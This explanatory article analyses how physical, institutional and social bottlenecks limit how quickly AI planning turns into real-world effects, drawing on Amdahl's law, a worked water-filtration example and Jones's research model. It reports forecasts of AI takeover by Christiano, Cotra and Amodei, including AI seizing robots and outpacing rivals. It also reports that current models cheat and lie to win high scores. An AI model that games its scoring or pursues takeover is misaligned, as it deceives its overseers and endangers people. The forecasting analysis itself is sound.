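# Bottlenecks between AI planning and real-world outcomes

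## The steps between a plan and its effect

A bottleneck is the step or input that currently limits the speed of a whole process. Much of the argument over how quickly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the world is about the bottlenecks between deciding what to do and getting it done. For example, an AI system can draft a bridge design far faster than a team of engineers, but construction still has to wait for land, steel, a permit and a crew.

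The gap between a plan and its effect matters most to people judging how soon an AI-driven catastrophe could happen. Several prominent researchers moved their forecasts sharply closer in November 2026, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects some of their warnings. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano puts a potential AI takeover 6 to 12 months away on the present course. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expects that systems that had gone through a cycle of self-improvement could "very quickly develop novel weapons" and overpower humanity. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI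 safety community still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Cotra forecasts that AI systems will speed up AI research until they far surpass people, and that such systems could then act on the world very quickly. There is some evidence for the first claim. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models (Anthropic redacted the most important data). Faster research is weak evidence for the second claim, because AI research happens largely inside computers, while weapons are physical objects that someone has to make. Whether a catastrophe would follow superhuman AI by weeks or by years depends on what has to happen in between.

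### Three kinds of slow step

Some steps, such as experiments, building, transport and biological growth, take time because they are physical processes. Builders commonly allow about four weeks for concrete to reach its rated strength, and an engineer who calculates the load on a beam in a second instead of an afternoon still has to wait that long.

Institutional steps, such as permits, budgets, legislation and procurement, take time because organisations follow set procedures. If a town council rules on building applications once a month, an application that misses the agenda has to wait for the next meeting, however good it is.

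Social steps, such as recruiting, persuading and earning trust, depend on what other people are willing to do. A clinic that finds the ideal nurse today must still wait while she works out her notice elsewhere, and her new colleagues may want to watch her work for some months before they leave her in charge of a ward.

Real projects combine these kinds of waiting. A drug trial waits for a disease to run its course, for an ethics committee to approve the protocol, and for patients to volunteer. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they have different remedies. Extra equipment can ease a physical wait, and an official with enough authority can waive a procedure overnight, but neither does much to earn a stranger's trust.

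### Serial steps, the critical path and Amdahl's law

Wall-clock time is the actual time that passes, as opposed to the amount of thinking done in it. To measure one model, METR launches about 1,000 separate runs, which in theory should take about a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some runs need restarting, and several people check the suspicious ones by hand.

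The runs can be done in parallel, so more computers finish them sooner. The human check is a serial step, which means it cannot start until an earlier step has finished. METR makes the same distinction when it defines a long task. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do it in an hour. Debugging a complex system is hard to divide this way when each repair exposes a problem that nobody could have seen before.

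Project planners call the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another the critical path, and its length determines the earliest date a project can finish. Finishing sooner requires shortening a step on this path, but doing so can make another chain the longest. For example, suppose designing a house takes four months and getting an electricity connection, which happens at the same time, takes three. If the design took one day instead, the next stage could start only one month earlier, because it would still have to wait for the connection.

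Where all the steps form a single chain, Amdahl's law gives the arithmetic. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, about how much a computer gains from extra processors. Let *p* be the share of the original time that a faster method affects, and *s* the factor by which the method speeds that share up. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If the original time is 1, the affected share *p* takes *p*/*s* once it is sped up by a factor of *s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new, or 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

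*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI, gives the example of a shopping trip. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, and a car is ten times faster than the horse, so *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10. Going by car cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same. The trip now takes 72 minutes, which is 2.5 times faster overall. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − *p*), which is 3.

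Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the people most worried about AI, accept that a civilisation of minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they dispute the formula's assumption that the hour in the shop is fixed. If hard thinking can replace some of the experiments, the slow share of the work shrinks.

### A twelve-month plan

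A hypothetical plan makes the disagreements easier to compare. A firm wants to start using a new water-filtration process at a small plant. Designing the plant takes four months, getting approvals two, and construction three. Three rounds of tests follow, each lasting a month. They run in sequence because the engineers use the results of each round to choose the settings for the next. No two steps overlap, so all twelve months lie on the critical path. The table shows what happens if AI systems do the design work five or a hundred times faster and nothing else changes.

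| Step | Kind | Months now | Design 5 times faster | Design 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | thinking | 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Approvals | institutional | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Construction | physical | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three test rounds | physical | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 12 | 8.8 | 8.04 |

If the AI thinks 100 times faster, the design takes a little over a day and the whole plan takes about eight months, a speed-up of 1.49 out of a possible 1.5. Thinking 1,000 times faster would save roughly one more day. Most of the gain comes from the first fivefold increase in speed, which saves 3.2 of the 4 months that faster thinking alone could save.

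The table includes no thinking in the other eight months, but any real project would have some. Engineers have to analyse the data from each test, and officials have to read the application. If one week in each month of testing is analysis, making all the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the plan to about 7.3 months. Finding more work that counts as thinking therefore saves more time than speeding up the known thinking further.

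An AI that thinks at a hundred times human speed could do more than eight years' worth of human thinking during a one-month test. One of the main disputes is whether that thinking could make the second and third tests unnecessary.

### How fast, how many and how good

"Faster thinking" can mean one system thinking more quickly, more copies thinking at once, or better thinking. As of late 2026, AI systems are at very different points on these scales.

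Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a running comparison of more than 250 models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79 tokens a second in the autumn, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 83 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 97. Eighty tokens a second is about 3,600 words a minute. Adults read about 240 words a minute and type about 40, so the leading models write about 15 times as fast as people read and 90 times as fast as they type. K2 Horizon 375B is much faster, at 681 tokens a second, but it scores 18 on the leaderboard's intelligence index, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The fastest model listed, Celeris-1, reaches 1,663 tokens a second but has no score on the index.

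Models finish work more slowly than their writing speed suggests, because they produce a great deal of reasoning before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting took almost eleven minutes to reach the first word of its answer. METR describes agents as "several times faster" than human experts on whole tasks that the agents complete successfully, largely because they take fewer actions. Artificial Analysis lists 41.5 and 14.1 minutes per benchmark task for the top two entries in a newer edition of its leaderboard, which includes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents are also slow when they work through the menus and buttons of an ordinary screen. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75. The fivefold column is therefore closer to present practice than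 the hundredfold one, at least for work that agents can finish.

The number of copies has grown faster than their speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counts agents' running time in eight-hour "agent-workdays". Until June, its research organisation logged less agent time than human labour. By mid-August it logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every human one. By October it had reached 5.7 per researcher per day, according to a Russian trade-press account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least sixteen. These figures show how much agent time one company's researchers chose to use, not how many copies could run, which depends on computing capacity and money. The median researcher was already using about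 $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

Running more copies of an AI agent does not speed up progress proportionally. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, with computing power as a further limit. Economists have built this pattern into models of research. People are already part of the bottleneck, because an agent that needs steering has to wait for someone to steer it, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

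METR's "time horizon" is meant to measure how much an agent can do before it needs help. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an agent may finish the task in far less time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the four-month design stage would come within reach in about fifteen months.

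Agents do much worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report in the same series, estimates that their success rate on real research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks overstate those lengths 33-fold and 41-fold, respectively. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since METR uses tidy, self-contained tasks and times people who are new to the project. For a long plan, though, the stricter 80% threshold is the relevant one, because ten serial tasks that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only about one time in nine, unless the agent catches and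 repairs its own mistakes.

Quality is the hardest of the three to quantify. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because training by trial and error works well there. They do worse where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

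The filtration plant shows why it matters whether an argument relies on speed, extra copies or better thinking. Speed shortens the four months of design and any analysis in the other steps. Extra copies can share the design work, but they cannot run the second test before the first has finished. The firm could test several variants side by side, but it would then need more test rigs as well as more copies. With better thinking, the firm might get the plant right after one round of tests, which would save two months, while going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold speed saves a day.

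## The view that better thinking removes most of the waiting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, Bostrom writes, the 10,000-fold mind could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.)

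A fast mind has an advantage over a large group of ordinary minds, though it cannot speed up physical events such as a cup falling. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact. Someone working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together are only a bit quicker than one.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online companion to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that a machine superintelligence would probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as humans on existing computer hardware. Today's leading models are nowhere near that fast. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says that billions of agents thinking "much faster than us" could come soon.

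Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some waiting would remain, but a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human could do 27 years of thinking in each day of it. Such a mind would be willing to think for years to shorten the wait by a day. In the companion to If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a civilisation of Marie Curies and John von Neumanns running at that speed. Its members would notice that waiting for experimental results was their main bottleneck and would work on reducing it. The companion lists six ways to do so. Some shorten a round of testing, some reduce the number of rounds, and some remove the test.

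### Finding the answer in old data

A test is unnecessary if earlier observations contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested the prediction by photographing stars near the Sun during the total eclipse of 29 May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares count eight years between theory and test, and argue that the wait did not delay any real progress. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, but scientists gave this little weight because the observation was older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the rule of counting only new observations as a crutch needed by communities prone to hindsight bias, confirmation bias and cheating.

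The history mostly supports this view. The eight years began in 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight by the Sun. He finished general relativity in November 1915, and it doubled the predicted angle. He had corrected his own mistake by thinking, before any astronomer managed to measure the effect. About half of the eight years was therefore thinking time, which a faster mind would have shortened.

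However, Einstein could skip the wait only because astronomers had already collected the data. They had been timing Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun since the seventeenth century, and Urbain Le Verrier worked out the discrepancy in the planet's orbit in 1859. An AI predicting how a new filter membrane clogs has no such records unless somebody has already tested similar membranes.

Old data can also fit more than one theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the same result without an ether. The 1887 measurement could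 not show which theory was right, but thinking still helped, because Einstein's account needed fewer special assumptions.

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about how much can be learned from old data in his story *That Alien Message*, which the blogger titotal quotes and examines. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. For a falling apple, the two theories' predictions differ by around one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Even if the superintelligence thought of the right theory, it would still need a test to know that the theory was right.

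Yudkowsky and Soares say that good reasoners need not share the human failings that make fresh tests necessary. But current AI systems have some of these failings. Christiano and Wiblin report that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. A research community of such models would need fresh tests for the same reason human scientists do.

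### Making each round shorter

When a test is unavoidable, a reasoner can look for a faster one that is about as reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a civilisation with space flight could have checked Einstein's theory in less than a day, using clocks on satellites. They also think a sufficiently capable civilisation could have built telescopes and observed the effects of black holes in under eight years. But a better idea in 1915 would not have put a satellite in orbit. The first one flew in 1957 and depended on decades of earlier engineering.

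Engineers run cheaper tests based on the same idea. The filtration firm might push dirtier water through its filter at higher pressure and see in a week what would take a month in normal use. This only works if the filter fails the same way under these harsher conditions as in normal use.

Running many rough tests at once also shortens the round, if the rough tests are quicker. Averaging *n* independent results divides the random error by √*n*, so if a quick test has ten times the random error of a slow one, a hundred quick tests match the slow one. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the quick tests share. If small filters on a laboratory bench clog differently from full-sized ones, averaging a thousand bench tests will not correct for the difference.

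Better instruments shorten every later round, but they take time to build. If a plan has *n* rounds of length *t*, an instrument that makes each round *s* times faster saves *nt*(1 − 1/*s*). Doubling the speed of three one-month rounds saves a month and a half, so waiting two months for the instrument would delay the plan by half a month. The firm would do better to build the instrument while the plant is under construction, because the work would then not delay the project.

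Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, for example, replacing many separate requests to a drug laboratory with one request for a microbe engineered to make all the drugs. They expect much of AI's power to come from very small machines, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies stresses how quickly such machines can work. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, and a population of algae can double in less than a day.

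Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA, as an example of people attacking bottlenecks. The project was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They say improved methods and equipment made it possible to map most of the genome in the last two years.

The project did speed up sharply, but somewhat earlier than that. In June 2000, after a little over a year of intensive sequencing, the teams announced a working draft covering about 90% of the genome. They then spent nearly three years closing gaps and correcting errors. Better methods helped, but so did hundreds of new automated sequencing machines and much more money. After the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome privately within three years, the Wellcome Trust, which funded much of the British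 work, roughly doubled its contribution. The extra machines were especially useful because laboratories can read separate stretches of DNA at the same time. Researchers could not read the last 8% or so until 2022, when they had machines that could handle much longer stretches. The case strongly supports the claim that people can remove a bottleneck once they notice it, but does little to show that they can do it by thinking alone.

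### Running fewer rounds

A single complicated test can answer several questions if someone can untangle the results, which reduces the number of rounds. Suppose the filtration plant has to choose a pressure, a membrane and a cleaning schedule, each from four options, and each round of testing takes a month. Testing one choice per round would take three months and twelve runs on four rigs. Testing every combination in a single month would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rigs.

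For about a century, statisticians have used an arrangement called a Latin square, which would need only 16 rigs here. Each option for one choice appears exactly once with each option for the other two, so the engineers can work out the effect of each choice separately, provided the choices do not affect one another. If the best cleaning schedule depends on the membrane, the 16 results may mislead them. A better understanding of filters would help the engineers predict such effects. It might also let them rule out two of the four options for each choice in advance, leaving only eight combinations to test.

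All of this assumes that the right option is on the list. Often the first round reveals a problem that nobody had thought of, and the second round is run to deal with it. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an unsigned FAQ answer sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, makes the same qualification, recommending many parallel experiments when choosing them does not require the results of a long chain of earlier ones.

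Yudkowsky and Soares say people make this trade when they build space probes. Software is easy to change, so programmers release code that does not quite work and fix what breaks. A probe is expensive to replace, so its engineers design it carefully, pack in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose instruments they can control from Earth if they later think of something new to try.

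Space probes show that people think more and test less when tests are expensive. But the work is still slow, since engineers commonly spend years on design and hardware testing before launch. Engineers also learned much of what they know from failures. NASA's first six Ranger missions to the Moon all failed before the seventh sent back close-up pictures in 1964, and later engineers could design more carefully partly because of those failures.

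Finally, a designer can skip the test by taking the ten best guesses and building something that works whichever is right. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which they say carried two clocks, one programmed with Einstein's theory and one without. This removes the test as a separate stage, but the designer has to pay for equipment to cover every guess, and one of the guesses has to be right. That is easy with only two possible clock rates. The filtration firm could install adjustable pumps and leave room for two kinds of membrane, then find the best settings while the plant was supplying water, if the regulator allowed it.

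### Choosing a different route

A superintelligence might also avoid a slow project. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* suggests that it could search all the technologies it might develop and choose the path that needs the least experimentation, even if people would have chosen another. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI would not have to build its own industry first, because it could use human computers, laboratories and factories until it had something better.

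This is a good reason not to read too much into the historical cases. The Human Genome Project had to sequence the human genome, however difficult the last 8% was, while an AI with a broad goal could pick an easier target. But an easier target has to exist, and the AI has to recognise it. Often nobody knows how hard a technology is to develop until they try.

### Cotra's claim about rapid invention

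Ajeya Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent new technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks that within a year or two they would reach "truly sci-fi technologies" such as molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines that can build things precisely and copy themselves) or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. She assumes that AI has already taken over AI research. In her Planned Obsolescence predictions for 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year.

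In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a laboratory with AI able to replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects such systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The remaining physical work would then mainly be putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

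Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) agrees it is quite plausible that automating AI research could produce AI far better than human experts, which is the first part of this argument. It objects to the second part for assuming that a shortage of very able workers is the main obstacle to new technology. How long a technology takes also depends on how hard it is to develop, and Epoch notes that almost nobody has estimated that difficulty for these technologies. It proposes choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and estimating how long they would need to develop it.

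Epoch mentions two predictions to show that such reasoning can work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early with his idea of relaying communications through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. These examples also show that a correct idea can take a long time to be put into practice. AI would not necessarily have to wait as long, because for much of that time few people were working on the problem, and the engineers who eventually did still had a lot of thinking to do.

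*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that people would develop molecular nanotechnology within about 500 years, and estimates that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could do it in "five years or so". That estimate is 500 divided by 100, so it treats all 500 years as time that can be sped up. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the time were waiting that thinking could not remove, the AI would need about ten years, and if 10% were, about 55. To fit the same 500 years into Cotra's two years, the unavoidable waiting would have to be less than 0.4% of the total. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that better thinking keeps shrinking that share, so the disagreement is about how small it can get.

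The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the wait could remain long. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way to build tiny self-copying machines, but suspects this would require a new approach that takes decades to develop. He also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such work because automating it is profitable, and that very capable systems could learn the rest by experimenting efficiently.

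In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra places Yudkowsky and Soares's view at the far end of a range. They expect a superintelligence to have extreme effects on the physical world almost at once, while many others who expect the same technologies think AI would pass through intermediate stages first. She also explains why neither side persuades the other. People who expect slow change have seen many predictions of a sudden boom fail, so they assume that any persuasive story has left out some bottlenecks. People who expect fast change keep hearing that there must be bottlenecks, but the particular ones they examine seem to slow things down without ruling out growth far above today's.

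### The filtration plan with one round of tests

Even if AI does the design 100 times faster and better thinking also changes the testing, approvals still take two months and construction still takes three.

| Testing | Months of testing | Whole plan, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, as before | 3 | 8.04 |
| Three rounds, each twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.54 |
| Three rounds merged into one | 1 | 6.04 |
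| No separate tests | 0 | 5.04 |

Merging the three rounds into one cuts the plan to about six months, half its original length. The Latin square requires 16 rigs instead of four, so part of that saving comes from extra equipment. Even if the firm skipped the tests, it would still need five months for approvals and construction. An AI might shorten these too, for example by finding a design that fits inside an existing building and needs no new permit, but only if the firm has such a building and the rules allow it.

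## The view that gains from intelligence are limited by everything else

Yudkowsky and Soares expect better thinking to remove most of the waiting in a plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expects AI to become far more capable than people, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he thinks the waiting would shrink more slowly and never quite disappear. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think such a country would transform the world within days, or that it would add very little.

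In economics, the marginal return is the gain from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that can hold a project back when intelligence is plentiful. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow and researchers often have to run experiments in sequence. Data can also be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a more intelligent physicist would also lack those measurements, but might get a bigger particle accelerator built sooner. Some systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, are too complex for anyone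 to predict far ahead. People also impose limits through laws, habits and fears, which Amodei thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, physical laws limit how fast a signal can travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

The limits that people impose slow down only an AI that respects them. Amodei assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm anyone, and treats an AI that is willing to do so as a separate danger.

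Amodei thinks these limits would hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he expects it to gradually loosen some of them. It could help researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or help governments run better clinical trials. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence could loosen such limits, so the two sides mainly disagree about how quickly this would happen.

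### Why biology might go about ten times faster

Amodei, who used to work in biology, estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

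Amodei's main reason is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He also thinks many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, he says people first saw CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

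The history of CRISPR gives his argument only partial support. Japanese researchers noticed the repeating sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. Francisco Mojica found in the early 2000s that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, and he needed databases of sequenced viruses to find the match. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A faster reader might have found the match sooner, but some of the 25 years were spent collecting data and running experiments.

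Amodei limits his estimate to about a tenfold speedup because experiments and equipment take time and need several rounds of improvement. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. If a new treatment needs five year-long rounds of experiments, each building on the last, AI could develop a hundred treatments in parallel in five years, but it could not finish any of them in one. More intelligence and more laboratories would therefore produce more results in a decade without producing the first ones much sooner.

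Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect a small benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 worked very well and won approval in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a very good drug could go from start to finish in about a year. Researchers can recruit patients faster for smaller trials, but doctors still have to wait to see whether the patients stay well.

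In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei applies the same picture to the dangers of AI. He still assumes that AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed and that slow responses from the physical world might limit it. He adds that AI may be only one to two years away from building its next generation by itself. He estimates that the country of geniuses could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries took, and he thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Without a body, it could still take control of existing robots and vehicles, design new ones, or act through people it had never met. Limits on scientific progress therefore do not reassure him much about safety. A side that makes decisions ten times as fast can win a contest even if all its projects take months, because its opponents face the same delays.

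### A model of research with bottlenecks

Amodei gives reasons for his tenfold figure but no way to calculate it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and builds a model to measure them. He treats research as a large set of tasks done by either people or machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. In his model, the effect of AI on progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest, which he calls θ (theta).

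If *r* is the amount of work that gets done on each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ).

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the slowest tasks. Amdahl's law uses the same mean. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more productive. The ordinary average rises from 1 to about 500, but the harmonic mean rises only to just under 2, and no further improvement to the first task could raise it above 2.

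Jones then supposes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between tasks to make the fastest possible progress. Wages account for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves about a third for machines and everything else. Let *s* be this share, and suppose machines become λ (lambda) times better at the tasks they already do. With θ = −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

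1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/√λ)².

With *s* = 1/3, machines that are a hundred times better (λ = 100) make progress 2.04 times as fast. As λ grows without limit, *s*/√λ shrinks to zero and the speedup approaches 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

### Why the ceiling is 2.25 and not 1.5

Amdahl's law would give a ceiling of only 1.5 here, as for the filtration plan, where design is also a third of the whole. The extra gain comes from spending money that no longer has to go to the machines.

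Suppose the filtration plan costs $3 million, including $1 million for design. If AI made design instant and free, the firm could spend that million on the remaining steps, which take eight months, raising their budget from $2 million to $3 million. If 1.5 times the money made those steps 1.5 times as fast, they would take five and a third months. Removing the design time and speeding up the remaining steps would each make the plan 1.5 times as fast, so the whole plan would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

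The second factor of 1.5 assumes that twice the money gets twice as much done on any task. This is reasonable for a whole field of research, where extra money can pay for more projects at once, but much less so for a single plan. Extra money would not make officials decide sooner, and a month-long test lasts a month however many rigs the firm buys, so these steps get only the first factor. If extra crews cut construction from three months to two, the filtration plan would take seven months, which is 1.7 times as fast as before.

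### Doing more tasks matters more than doing them better

Some of the machine share goes to buildings, materials and laboratory equipment that AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling falls to 1/(5/6)², or 1.44.

The ceiling rises quickly if AI also takes over work that people do now. Let *h* be the share of today's human research tasks that people still do. With infinitely good machines and θ = −1, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *s*)*h*)², so halving *h* quadruples the ceiling. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, *h* is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. If it takes over 90%, *h* is 0.1 and the ceiling is 225.

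The table applies Jones's formulas to machines that improve by different amounts. It assumes, as he does, that machines now do half of all research tasks.

| What AI does | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.44 |
| All of the machine tasks | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Also a quarter of the human tasks | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Also half of the human tasks | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
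| Also 90% of the human tasks | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Research speeds up more when AI ten times better than today's machines takes over half of the human tasks than when infinitely good AI takes over a quarter. Even machines a hundred times better than today's give only 59, so real machines would fall far short of 225.

Automating every task is not enough either if the machines are no better than they are now. Machines do half of the tasks for a third of the money, so in this model they are about four times as cost-effective as people at those tasks. If they took over all research and kept the same average advantage, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

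Jones finds that AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up became possible. By this measure, Amodei's forecast for biology requires AI to do most of what biologists do, which he assumes it will. He pictures an AI that designs experiments, then controls laboratory robots or tells people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. But when a student prepares samples on an AI's instructions, that work counts as a human task in Jones's model until a robot can do it. The tenfold figure therefore depends on laboratory robots as well as on intelligence.

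The figures also apply to the first burst of progress. Jones expects the long-run gain to be smaller in many fields, because new ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

### How firm is the value of θ?

The results depend heavily on θ. If θ is −1/2, so that slow tasks hold the others back less, infinitely good machines speed up progress 3.4 times instead of 2.25 times. If the machines also take over 90% of the human tasks, the ceiling is 3,375 times instead of 225. If θ is −2, the two ceilings are 1.8 and 58 times.

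Jones takes his value of −1 for θ from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how research output depended on the people doing it in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was apparently below zero in every field, with a median estimate of about −1. This is good evidence that weak contributions hold back strong ones. It is less direct evidence about AI, because the study compared people, not machines, and AI could improve one task by far more than replacing one scientist with another would.

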